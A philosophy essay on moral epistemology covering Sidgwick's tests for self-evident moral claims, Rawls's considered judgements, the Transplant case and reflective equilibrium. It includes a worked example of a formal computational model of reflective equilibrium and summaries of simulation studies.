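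The reflection test requires a person to consider carefully whether the claim really seems self-evident to her. Sidgwick thought that people tend to call whatever they desire desirable, and that they often mistake strong feelings and habits for intuitions. For example, someone who knows her society's etiquette sees what is polite as immediately as she sees what is right, and only on reflection realises that custom is the final authority on politeness. Sidgwick suspected that some of our moral rules also rest on custom, since we easily notice the conventional element in other people's.

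Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, points out that Sidgwick worded this test as if it could establish self-evidence by itself, which would make the others unnecessary. Hurka takes it to establish only that the claim really does seem self-evident to the person. Similarly, someone can confirm that a line looks bent to her without establishing that it is bent.

The consistency test requires that apparently self-evident claims not conflict with one another. If two of them do, at least one is mistaken, though the test does not show which. Sidgwick complained that moralists treated conflicts between their ultimate rules as a detail to sort out later. He thought a conflict proved that at least one rule needed a qualification, and the qualified rule might no longer seem self-evident.

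The agreement test compares my judgement with other people's. If someone else denies what I affirm, one of us is wrong. Sidgwick held that if I have no more reason to suspect error in her mind than in my own, comparing the two judgements "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". He noticed that people affirm the claim again when they think about the claim itself, and return to neutrality when they think about the other person. He thought this alternation was very different from scientific certainty.

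Arithmetic supports him. Suppose two people are each right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, and the probability of the reverse is the same, so each has an even chance of being right. If the first person is right 90 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and her chance of being right is about 69 per cent. So she may keep some confidence if she has reason to think herself the better judge. That reason can't simply be that the other person got this question wrong, or everyone could dismiss everyone who disagreed with them.

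### The duty to keep promises

Sidgwick thought that if any everyday moral rule was an axiom, it was the rule that people ought to keep their promises. It seemed simpler and more definite than the others, and moralists were particularly confident in it.

The rule needs some qualifications to be precise, and nearly everyone accepts them once they hear them. Both parties must have understood the promise in the same sense, the recipient can cancel it, and it can't override the promiser's earlier definite obligations. Sidgwick compared this with the definition of a circle. Most people could not produce the definition, but on hearing it they recognise what they meant by perfect roundness.

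Conscientious people disagree about other qualifications. They dispute whether a promise binds someone who made it because of false statements, under compulsion, or before circumstances changed. They also dispute whether she must keep it when doing so would burden her out of all proportion to the benefit, or would harm the person she promised, who does not realise this. Sidgwick thought a majority might agree on some of these questions, but that there would never be a clear consensus. Once someone has considered them, he wrote, her confidence in the rule turns into "hesitation and perplexity".

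The rule that one should keep promises seems self-evident and is accepted by almost everybody while it is vague, but once it is precise enough to pass the clarity test, people no longer agree on it or find it self-evident. Sidgwick reached similar conclusions about the other common rules, including the rule against lying, since most people allow some lies to children, invalids and enemies. He came to think that the duty to keep a promise depends on the expectations one has raised, and its strength on the harm that disappointing them would do. This suggested to him that the rule derives from utilitarianism. He still allowed that common morality may guide ordinary people perfectly well in ordinary circumstances, even though it contains no axioms.

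Hurka objects that Sidgwick overlooked an alternative to absolute rules, namely duties that hold other things equal, which W. D. Ross later called prima facie duties. In Ross's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across the victims of an accident. She has a duty to keep her promise and a stronger duty to help. She should help, but should also feel some compunction about breaking the promise, and may owe her friend something to make up for it. The claims that one ought, other things equal, to keep promises and to help the injured are consistent, so Sidgwick was wrong to treat a conflict between duties as a contradiction.

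This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves much of the vagueness. Ross said that the boundaries of a promise depend on conditions that both parties accepted, perhaps tacitly. Hurka grants that people can still disagree about what counts as tacit acceptance. He also thinks Sidgwick had a point in expecting anyone who intuits a duty as self-evident to be able to tell what it covers.

Vagueness is a less serious problem for case verdicts. Someone can judge that the surgeon may not operate without saying exactly when killing is wrong, just as someone can recognise a chair without defining "chair". A verdict on one fully described situation can be precise without a long list of qualifications, so the vagueness that made the promise rule fail is no reason to prefer rules to verdicts.

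### Sidgwick's own axioms

Sidgwick thought that three very abstract principles really were self-evident, as much as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals:

- Justice: if an act is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between the two cases besides the fact that they are different people.
- Prudence: the mere fact that one moment of a person's life comes later than another is no reason for her to care about it less.
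- Benevolence: each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or he is less able to know or achieve it.

Sidgwick derived benevolence from two further intuitions. One was that no individual's good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The other was that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at a part of it. To reach utilitarianism, he still needed the claim that the good is happiness, for which he gave a separate and less direct argument.

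Hurka argues that Sidgwick never examined these axioms as strictly as he had examined the duty to keep promises. The benevolence axiom leaves unclear whether people should maximize total or average good. Utilitarians also have to compare pleasures, and Sidgwick admitted that he could compare even his own only to a limited extent. Yet he did not count this against utilitarianism. He relied on two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, as evidence that others agreed with the axioms, but Kant certainly did not think that one may lie or kill whenever it does the most good.

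Sidgwick also claimed that an ordinary person would "unhesitatingly" agree that it is wrong to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness when nobody else gains. Hurka replies that Sidgwick had not asked anybody, and that many people would find this too strict. Even if Sidgwick was right about ordinary people, their agreement would not settle Transplant, because the surgeon is not pursuing her own happiness. A person could accept that he must never put his own lesser good ahead of someone else's greater good and still think that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

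To conclude that the surgeon in Transplant should operate, a utilitarian needs the claim that everyone ought, all things considered, to do whatever produces the most good. Hurka thinks Sidgwick moved between this claim and a weaker one without noticing. The weaker claim, which many people would accept, is that one ought, other things equal, to promote everyone's good. But this allows a duty not to kill to outweigh the duty to promote good. The stronger claim rules that out, but a great many people reject it, often because of cases like Transplant. So, like the duty to keep promises, the benevolence axiom has no single form that passes every test.

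One defence of Sidgwick accepts the weaker axioms and adds that no other moral principle passed the tests, so nothing is left to outweigh benevolence. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then rest partly on a long argument against its rivals, and so would not be self-evident. That argument also has a gap, because according to Hurka, Sidgwick only briefly mentioned the principle that harming people is worse than failing to help them, which best fits the Transplant verdict. Sidgwick can hardly have shown that no rival survives if he barely examined this one.

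### Egoism against benevolence

Sidgwick found one failure in his own results. He accepted the principle of benevolence, but he also thought it irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. He considered the difference between one individual and another real and fundamental. An egoist can therefore say that his own happiness concerns him in a way that nobody else's does. If he never claims that his happiness is good from the universal point of view, the utilitarian can't argue from that claim to the equal importance of everyone's happiness.

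Suppose a man can give up ten units of his own happiness to give a stranger eleven. Benevolence requires him to do it, but rational egoism requires him not to. The axiom of prudence produces this conflict if it means that one ought to pursue one's own greatest good whatever happens to others, and Hurka argues that Sidgwick often understood it this way. If the axiom only forbids preferring one time to another, there is no conflict, since someone can treat all times and all people alike.

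The two principles would recommend the same acts if God rewarded people for doing their duty. But Sidgwick had no intuition that God did this, and he did not think that wanting it to be true was much evidence for it. Without some such connection, he admitted, our apparent intuitions about how it is reasonable to act contradicted each other, and so would seem to be illusory. Sympathy, education and self-interest would still guide people, but reason would not settle conflicts between duty and self-interest. He left open whether avoiding the contradiction was reason enough to believe that the two coincide.

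Sidgwick's own consistency test implies that at least one of the two principles contains an error. A philosopher who admits only premises that are certain can then use neither until she knows where the error lies. A philosopher who treats the principles as fallible evidence can keep both with less confidence and look for other evidence that favours one of them. For her, the four tests work better as reasons to give a claim less weight than as conditions for admitting it.

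### Rawls's considered judgements

Rawls thought Sidgwick had anticipated his method, but Peter Singer reads Sidgwick as relying on self-evident propositions, as Skelton (2010) explains in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*. Whatever the right reading, Sidgwick screened verdicts mostly by examining the claim, while Rawls examined the state of the person making it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999, revised from the 1971 edition) wanted to start from considered judgements, which are those likely to show people's moral capacities without distortion. The person judging should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. So he thought we could leave aside judgements that people make hesitantly, or when they are upset or frightened or stand to gain. He pointed out that much the same conditions apply to judgements of any kind. A tennis umpire, for example, should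 know the rules, have a clear view of the line and have no money on the match.

Rawls (1951) had set out a stricter version twenty years before the book, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He began by describing competent judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, have open minds, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He left moral opinions out of the description because he planned to test moral principles against these judges' decisions. If he had defined a competent judge as someone who accepts certain principles, the test would have been circular.

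He then set seven conditions on their judgements:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak.
5. The judge feels certain.
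6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way.
7. The judge has not reached the decision by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The last condition also prevents circularity, since it removes answers that a utilitarian or her critic has drawn straight from her own theory.

### The Transplant verdict in both screens

Sidgwick meant his tests for general premises, and he would probably have treated a clash between utilitarianism and one verdict as a minor discrepancy. But the tests can still help someone judge how good the verdict is.

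The clarity test shows that the verdict is ambiguous, because some readers may be judging the surgeon rather than the operation. A person willing to cut up a healthy patient is frightening, and a utilitarian can agree that we should not want people like her in hospitals. The verdict counts against act utilitarianism only if it means that operating is wrong in the situation described.

To apply the reflection test, the reader asks whether she is reporting a rule she absorbed from medicine or law, as people report rules of etiquette. She can imagine a country whose laws permit surgeons to perform the operation. If it no longer seems wrong to her there, her verdict came from legal or professional custom. Most readers would probably still think it wrong.

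The consistency test is harder to pass. The verdict about the surgeon contradicts the strong form of benevolence, so anyone who finds both self-evident is mistaken about at least one. The verdict is consistent with the view that a bystander may turn a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but the axiom of justice implies that the two cases must then differ in some way that matters. Philosophers still disagree about what the difference is. Their disagreement is a reason for less confidence in the pair of verdicts, though it does not show that there is no difference.

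The agreement test also causes trouble. Everyone Thomson asked condemned the operation, but some able utilitarians defend it. If a critic of utilitarianism has no independent reason to think them worse judges than herself, Sidgwick's rule would make her neutral about the operation. But the same rule would make the utilitarian neutral about the strong form of benevolence, which the critic denies. So a utilitarian can't use the rule to discard the verdict and keep her principle. If the utilitarian's answer about the surgeon comes straight from her principle, Rawls's seventh condition excludes it, and the disagreement is about the principle.

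The verdict fits the conditions in *A Theory of Justice* well. A reader can know all the relevant facts, because the story stipulates them. She can think about the case calmly, and few readers expect to gain from the answer. If anything, someone who imagined herself as equally likely to be any of the six would have a five-in-six chance of being saved by the operation, so self-interest would incline her to approve of it. Most people are also confident in the verdict.

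The 1951 conditions exclude Transplant because it is hypothetical. Rawls wanted judges to decide familiar problems on which they had already had a chance to reflect. This is a sensible worry about a case as contrived as Transplant. But excluding every imaginary case would also remove Gettier's job applicants and a good deal of moral philosophy, and some imaginary cases are quite ordinary. Rawls leaves this condition off the list in *A Theory of Justice*. It seems better to give a verdict less weight the further the imaginary case is from anything people have experienced.

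### Whether to drop hesitant verdicts

Both versions of Rawls's filter exclude judgements that people make without confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Joseph Raz objected that if Rawls wanted to describe our moral capacity, leaving out some of the judgements it produces was self-defeating. Hesitant judgements are more likely to turn out wrong, but that is no reason to exclude them before comparing them with the rest. T. M. Scanlon defends a more modest version of the rule as a practical compromise, since nobody can account for every judgement at once.

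In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight doubts that the rule is even a good place to start. In a slightly simplified version of his example, two principles, P and Q, imply opposite verdicts on ten cases. A person leans weakly towards P's verdict in nine of them and is very confident of Q's verdict in the tenth. If she drops her hesitant verdicts, only the tenth remains, so Q fits her judgements perfectly even though P matched nine of the original ten.

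Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the nine weak verdicts favours P by 1.5 to 1, the firm one favours Q by 20 to 1, and the verdicts are independent. Together the weak verdicts favour P by 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38 to 1, so overall the evidence favours P by nearly 2 to 1. But if the nine cases are variants of one story, they count only once, and the evidence favours Q by about 13 to 1. Knight is right that the weak verdicts can matter, but how much they matter depends on how independent they are.

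Transplant is a more realistic example. Many people hesitate over the version in which the surgeon herself wounded the five, but that is the version that tests the amendment giving special weight to her own killings. If critics had to drop hesitant verdicts, they would lose their most relevant evidence against the amendment. They should be able to use the verdict, as long as they say that it is hesitant.

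Screening by confidence can also remove judgements worth keeping. The encyclopedia describes Knight's example of someone with far-right convictions who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in them. The filter would keep the convictions and remove the attraction that might have led the person to give them up.

### The person who calmly approves of random killing

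Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more serious problem in 2010. They imagined a person who judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, so Rawls's filter would admit the judgement. Even if he then found principles that fitted it perfectly, it would be unreasonable for him to believe them.

Knight's proposal to exclude judgements that rest on logical or factual mistakes would not help, because this person need not have made any. Kelly and McGrath suggest a stronger condition, that people should start only from judgements they are justified in holding. Gerald Gaus agrees, and calls clearly unjustified beliefs liabilities.

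Scanlon and Kenneth Walden refuse to settle in advance which judgements these are. Walden thinks we are left with reflection when we can't state the standards for good belief before considering the subject. On his view, people have to work out what counts as justified as they go along. This seems right as far as it goes, because anyone who wanted to exclude unjustified judgements at the start would need a theory of justification, and philosophers test those theories with verdicts about cases, such as that of the deceiving demon's victims.

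The stronger condition also has a practical difficulty. Kelly and McGrath's killer thinks his judgement is justified, so if we tell him to start only from justified judgements, he will start from this one. The condition lets other people say what is wrong with his reasoning, but it doesn't help him discover it.

Sidgwick's agreement test might exclude the killer's judgement. The killer can see that almost everyone denies what he affirms, and unless he has some independent reason to think himself a better judge, he ought to lose confidence. The sixth of Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude his judgement for a similar reason. In *A Theory of Justice*, by contrast, Rawls counted only the views of the author and the reader, who were to use other people's opinions just to clear their own heads. Knight thinks that people must take the judgements of others seriously, though he leaves the final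 decision to the individual. So the example is a good objection to a filter applied to one person alone. Rawls could have answered it by keeping his earlier condition, but that would not have answered a version in which everyone in a society approved of random killing and nobody had met an outsider.

Even when everyone agrees, we still need a reason to think that calm, confident judgements are true. Richard Brandt pressed this point against Rawls. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, calls it the input objection: if the judgements that go into a method have no credibility, those that come out are not justified either. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, conceded that it would be good to have satisfactory credentials for considered judgements. Cloos thinks philosophers should provide them, and proposes bringing back the competent judge and adding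 stricter filters. But stricter filters remove only the errors their designer has thought of, so they do not show that the remaining judgements are reliable.

### Whether to screen at all

David Lewis would admit every opinion and sort them later. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends a similar position. Some critics of Rawls's filter think it is too weak and want a better one, while others accept his method but think the filter excludes too much. The paper sides with the second group. It argues that adjusting principles and judgements to each other can lead to reasonable commitments without a strong filter, and that this method is more plausible without Rawls's weak one.

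The strongest support for this comes from the judgements that Rawls's conditions would exclude. An enslaved person who judges slavery unjust has much to gain if others agree, and is probably angry and afraid. Read literally, the conditions would exclude her judgement along with the slaveholder's and leave the matter to comfortable people with no stake in it. Yet her stake in the answer is also why she knows so much about what slavery is like. Rawls worried that people pay too much attention to their own interests, but people with nothing at stake can also judge badly because they overlook the interests of others.

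Still, if nothing is screened out, a later stage has to catch all the errors, including errors that are consistent with one another. If twenty people read a summary of Transplant that left out the young man's refusal, a principle fitted to their answers would be fitted to the wrong case. Checking what they read takes a moment, and there is no reason to wait for a conflict.

It is sensible to exclude verdicts that rest on a misreading of the case and to keep the rest, noting how people came to make them. The verdict of someone who is frightened or has a stake in the outcome then stays available, and others can ask whether this distorted her view or showed her something they had missed. This is also fairer to a critic who uses Transplant, since she can admit that the case is strange without having to withdraw it.

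Neither filtering verdicts nor keeping notes on them will reveal a mistake that a whole society learned in childhood, because people can be calm, informed, disinterested and unanimous about it. Sidgwick's remedy was to look at the moral codes of other ages and countries, where the conventional part is easier to see, and then to suspect that one's own code has a conventional part too.

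## Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other: reflective equilibrium

A reader who has chosen which verdicts to use may still see one of them contradict a principle she finds convincing. She could then change the principle or dismiss the verdict. Many moral philosophers allow both. They use a procedure that began as an answer to a question about logic, revising principles and judgements in the light of each other until the two agree. Rawls called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

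### From inferences to verdicts

Goodman (1955) argued in *The New Riddle of Induction* that we justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the general rules of deduction, and that we justify those rules by showing that they match the deductions we accept. Suppose someone reasons that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion sounds right, but the same rule would let her infer from "all cats are animals" and "some animals are dogs" that some cats are dogs. She won't accept that, so she gives up the rule and the inference about roses that relied on it.

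Goodman thought we should amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks "a rule we are unwilling to amend". He admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was harmless, because agreement between rules and accepted inferences is the only justification that either needs. He applied the same idea to induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

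Rawls brought the idea into ethics. In 1951 he looked for principles that a person could apply intelligently to reach the same verdicts as competent judges. He already allowed a principle to override a few verdicts if people who understood it came to feel that those verdicts were mistaken. In *A Theory of Justice* he distinguished two versions of the method. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgements, and corrects a few irregularities in those judgements. In the wide version she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls favoured the wide version. Ideally, she would consider every principle that her judgements could plausibly be made to fit and every relevant argument, but he doubted that anyone could do this. In practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

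### Two ways to settle Transplant

Suppose a reader thinks that the surgeon may not operate, that the bystander may turn the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that the person with the drug in Taurek's case should give it to the five. Act utilitarianism also seems right to her. It fits her verdicts about the trolley and the drug but implies that the surgeon should operate, so she has to give up at least one of these opinions.

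She might keep the verdict and look for another principle. One candidate is that people should save the greater number unless doing so requires using someone, without his consent, as the means of saving them. This consent principle forbids the operation, because the surgeon needs the young man's organs. It permits turning the trolley, because the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if he were absent. It also requires giving the drug to the five.

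She then tries new cases. In one, a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. The consent principle forbids this, and she agrees. In another of Thomson's cases, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them from behind if the one man's body did not stop it. The consent principle forbids turning the trolley here, but the reader at first thinks it permissible, as Thomson did. Thomson found it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track could matter. After some thought, the reader decides that this man is used just like the man on the footbridge and changes her verdict, so her principle now fits all her verdicts.

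She could instead have kept utilitarianism and given up the verdict on the surgeon. She would then want to explain why the operation had seemed so wrong. She might say that real surgeons never have the assurances this one has in the story, and that a firm habit of condemning such operations saves lives. The same explanation covers the man on the footbridge, so she gives up that verdict too. She can keep her verdict on the looping track, since turning the trolley saves more people. This state is also stable.

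Both routes follow the method correctly. On the first she gives up a general principle and one hesitant verdict, and on the second she gives up two verdicts that most people hold firmly. This difference favors the first route only if her firm verdicts are more likely to be true than her principle. She has more work to do on either route, because the consent principle forbids taking a drop of blood from an unwilling man to save a million people, and most people would probably want an exception.

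### What a wide equilibrium adds

Norman Daniels gave the wide version its standard form in 1979. It requires three sets of beliefs to fit together: considered moral judgements, moral principles, and background theories. The background theories can concern anything that bears on the choice between principles, such as what a person is, what morality is for, or how societies work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can also help assess devices such as Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be.

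A utilitarian can appeal to what a self-interested person would choose if they were equally likely to be any of the six people in Transplant. Her critic can reply that this treats six people as six possible lives of one person, and that nobody lives all six. Whether the imagined choice matters depends partly on a theory of persons, so an argument about persons may persuade a reader even if more discussion of the case would not.

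Daniels required background theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the verdicts that already support it. Suppose the reader defends the consent principle with a theory that people own their bodies, but her only reason for accepting the theory is her verdict about the surgeon. If that verdict favours the principle by 4 to 1, counting it again through the theory would seem to raise the odds to 16 to 1, although she has learned nothing new. The theory adds support only if she has other reasons for it, such as her views on medical experiments or forced labour.

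D. W. Haslett objected that this constraint encourages people to hold back some of their judgements so that they can use them later as independent support. Knight answered that it doesn't, because a judgement that supports the principle already counts in its favour whether or not anyone mentions it. Michael DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, since a person who invented her background beliefs to suit her verdicts would not be following the method anyway. But people invent beliefs in this way without noticing. DePaul also suggested that considering enough cases would expose a principle that fits only by accident. This works only if no single distortion affects all the cases.

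Wide equilibrium may not settle the choice between the two routes, because the utilitarian has background theories of her own. These include a view of morality as impartial concern for everyone and an account of how useful habits produce misleading reactions. She may have good independent reasons for both.

### The method as a calculation

Descriptions of the method often rely on words such as "fit" and "balance". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) replaces them with rules that a computer can follow. The model uses a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by valid inferences. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The theory's content is everything that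 follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

Three measures assess the result, each with a best value of 1. N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (misfit / N)². The misfit rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
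- Systematicity rewards theories that imply much from few principles. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)². A theory with no principles gets 0.
- Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept to her starting point. It equals 1 − (losses / N)², where losses are the initial commitments she has denied or dropped.

The score for a set of commitments and a theory is a weighted sum:

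score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness, where a + s + f = 1

The person begins with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. She then holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. When options tie for the highest score, she keeps her current choice if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. Each change raises the score, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so she must stop.

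In a small example based on Transplant, the list has five sentences: act utilitarianism, the consent principle, and the verdicts that the surgeon may not operate, that the bystander may turn the trolley, and that the five should get the drug. Both principles imply the verdicts on the trolley and the drug. The consent principle implies the verdict on the surgeon, while utilitarianism implies that he may operate, so each principle implies that the other is false. The reader starts out accepting every sentence except the consent principle, on which she has no view. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, as in Beisbart and colleagues' own examples.

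If she chooses utilitarianism as her theory, the misfit is 1 for the surgeon and 0.3 for the denial of the consent principle. If she chooses the consent principle, the misfit is 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for the consent principle itself. Either way, account is 1 − (1.3 / 5)², or about 0.93, and systematicity is 1 because each theory has one principle. The two theories are tied and all the others score lower, so she chooses between the two at random.

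Suppose utilitarianism wins the draw. She now reconsiders the verdict on the surgeon. If she keeps it, account is at best 0.96 and faithfulness is 1. If she reverses it and accepts everything else the theory implies, account is 1 and faithfulness is 0.96. Account has more weight, so she reverses the verdict and scores 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.996. Nothing changes after that. If the consent principle had won, she would have given up utilitarianism and also finished with 0.996. No other combination scores higher.

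The outcome depends on the weights. If account had weighed 0.10 and faithfulness 0.35, the reader who chose utilitarianism would have kept accepting both the theory and the verdict that contradicts it. Brandt complained in 1985 that the method amounts to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In the model, the extent to which this is true depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the weights.

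It is also easy to break the tie by adding a sixth sentence, that nobody may push the heavy man off the footbridge, which the reader accepts from the start. Utilitarianism then has a misfit of 2.3 and the consent principle 1.3. The consent principle wins, with a value for account of about 0.95 against about 0.85 for utilitarianism. But whatever misleads people about the surgeon may also mislead them about the footbridge, in which case the same error counts twice. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives every commitment the same weight, and suggest that a later version could vary the weights.

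One of their own examples shows another way to lose a verdict. A person with seven sentences adopts a broad principle that doesn't cover one of her verdicts, so she adds the verdict to her theory as an extra principle. She then brings her other commitments into line with the theory, which leaves the extra principle serving only to save that verdict. Removing it loses about 0.007 in account (0.35 × (1/7)²) and gains about 0.011 in systematicity (0.55 × (1/7)²), so she drops the extra principle and then the verdict. This process removes exceptions made only to save a mistaken verdict, but it would also remove a true verdict that no simple principle covers.

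### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points on the list of seven sentences. In 95 per cent of cases the person stopped at a state with the highest possible score. Of these states, 75 per cent were full equilibria, in which her commitments exactly match the content of her theory. When they varied the weights at random, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

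Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a larger test, with many more lists of sentences and many settings of the weights, and got less encouraging results. In the original model, 76 per cent of end points had the highest possible score, and the procedure could reach fewer than half of the highest-scoring states (chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*). Real people cannot survey every possible theory at each step, so Freivogel and Cacean also tested a version in which a person changes her attitude to only one sentence at a time. In that version, only 33 per cent of end points had the highest score. Full equilibria made up only about 9 per cent of end points in the original model, though some settings of the weights gave a much higher share (chapter *Full RE States*). So a reader who finds that no single adjustment improves her view of Transplant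 can't be sure that it is the best view available.

Two people who both reach an equilibrium may still disagree. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes a study in which Andreas Freivogel used the model to test this worry. He generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences each, and gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments. Of the starting points that led to any full equilibrium, about 77 per cent led to exactly one. When both starting points on a topic led to a single equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only about a quarter of cases. The views did move closer together, though, as about 7 per cent of the initial pairs were consistent with each other, compared with 31 per cent of the final pairs.

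Freivogel attributes this mainly to systematicity, because people who prefer simple theories have fewer to choose from. That explanation makes the result less reassuring than it looks. The sentences were placeholders and the inferences were random, so there was no truth to discover. Two readers might likewise come to agree about Transplant because they both like simple principles.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time, as readers of philosophy do. A person whose intuition about a case conflicts with her principle can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or allow cases to depart further from it. Every simulated person reached an equilibrium, but a community seldom settled on a small number of equilibria. People could diverge even if they began with the same principles and intuitions,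 because they handled conflicts differently. In a later study by the same two philosophers, which Brun and colleagues also describe, people announced their verdicts to one another and used them to break ties. The more people communicated, the more likely they were to converge, but agreement that comes from following other people's verdicts adds little evidence.

### Whether fit turns opinions into evidence

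In 1974 Peter Singer argued that Rawls was wrong to claim Sidgwick as a forerunner. On Singer's reading, Sidgwick compared utilitarianism with common morality only to win over people who already accepted common morality. Singer's deeper objection was that if a moral theory is valid because it fits people's considered judgements, its validity depends on whose judgements they are. Two societies with different judgements could then have contradictory theories that were both valid, and moral theory would only record what people think.

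Rawls came close to accepting this description. He compared describing our sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of grammar, and wrote that the method was "a kind of psychology" that didn't presuppose objective moral truths. If he was right, we learn about ourselves from Transplant, much as Goldman thinks we do. But defenders of wide equilibrium need not accept Rawls's description. A person who gives up her verdict on the surgeon after hearing an argument about habits is no longer recording the opinion she started with. And Singer has a similar problem with Sidgwick's axioms. He accepts them because they seem true to him, so they are still his opinions even if he calls them self-evident.

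Richard Brandt's input objection is harder to answer. He saw no reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a judgement matches its credibility, and a coherent set of beliefs can still be fiction.

*Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout from the Harvard seminar, sets out two replies by Daniels. The first is that Brandt's objection treats considered judgements as observation reports. We expect an observer to be reliable, but we expect someone who makes a moral judgement to give reasons, as we expect of someone who proposes a theory. This is true, but the reasons then need support, and in Transplant people are usually more certain of the verdict than of any reason for it. The second reply is that the demand is premature. Once we are closer to a wide equilibrium, we will know better what moral facts might be, and only then can we ask whether our judgements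 track them. This entitles philosophers to keep seeking equilibrium, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how much weight to give the verdict on Transplant today.

Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a small presumption in their favour, so we may give up any of them, but only for a reason. She also insists that commitments supporting one another must have independent motivation, because people can produce coherence by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. On her account, agreement among commitments can matter even if each has only a little credibility. Suppose ten independent judgements support the same principle, and each has a 55 per cent chance of correctly indicating whether the principle is true. Each favours the principle by 55 to 45, and together they favour it by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7 to 1. If each has only a 50 per cent chance, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many there are.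 So agreement among judgements can increase credibility they already have but can't create it, and Brandt can still ask why we should believe that our moral judgements have any.

T. M. Scanlon thinks Brandt concentrates on the input and neglects the process. Someone following the method works out exactly what she was judging, considers what might account for her judgement, and asks whether it still seems right. This scrutiny can improve a moral judgement, but she carries it out with the same moral sense that produced the judgement. Scanlon's reply therefore helps most with errors that come from confusion or carelessness.

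These replies show that someone who has followed the method is usually better placed than someone who hasn't. They don't show that the starting judgements are credible, which has to be established in some other way. A believer in the method can accept this because, as the handout points out, the method doesn't require coherence to be the only source of justification. Some beliefs could have support of their own, as Huemer and BonJour think, and the method could be a way of combining them.

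### The gambler's fallacy

The difficulty is particularly clear in Goodman's original proposal. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many people think a fair coin that has just landed tails four times is more likely to land heads next. On reflection, many of these people also accept the general rule that a result becomes likelier the longer it fails to appear. Stich and Nisbett even found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the rule. Such a gambler's inferences fit his rule and he is unwilling to change either, so on Goodman's account both are justified, even though the reasoning is plainly bad.

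The gambler has more to consider in a wide equilibrium. On a fair coin, four tails followed by a head has a probability of 1/32, the same as five tails in a row. So after four tails, the fifth toss is equally likely to land heads or tails. The calculation assumes that earlier tosses don't affect the next one, which he may deny. But he can collect a thousand runs of four tails, and he will find that heads comes next about half the time. If he accepts the result, he will have to give up his rule.

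He could still explain the result away, perhaps by deciding that counting tosses disturbs the coin. According to the handout, DePaul accepts that coherence can't guarantee that a person follows correct standards of evidence, such as avoiding the gambler's fallacy. Stich and Nisbett suggested that when we criticise an inference, we compare it with the rules that experts would accept in reflective equilibrium. This explains why we trust statisticians over gamblers, but many readers would have considered the textbook's author an expert.

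The gambler can test his reasoning by tossing a coin and counting the results, but if the reader's verdicts on killing contain a similar error, she has no such test to reveal it. She can consider arguments, other people's verdicts and theories about why she judges as she does. Whether these persuade her depends on what she already finds credible, which is what is in question.

### More than one equilibrium

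The reader who rejects utilitarianism and the one who rejects the verdict on the surgeon can both be in equilibrium. If equilibrium justifies a person's beliefs, both seem to have justified beliefs about the surgeon, although one of those beliefs must be false. David Copp added that a person's equilibrium may change over time even if the relevant facts do not, and what justifies her beliefs would then change with it.

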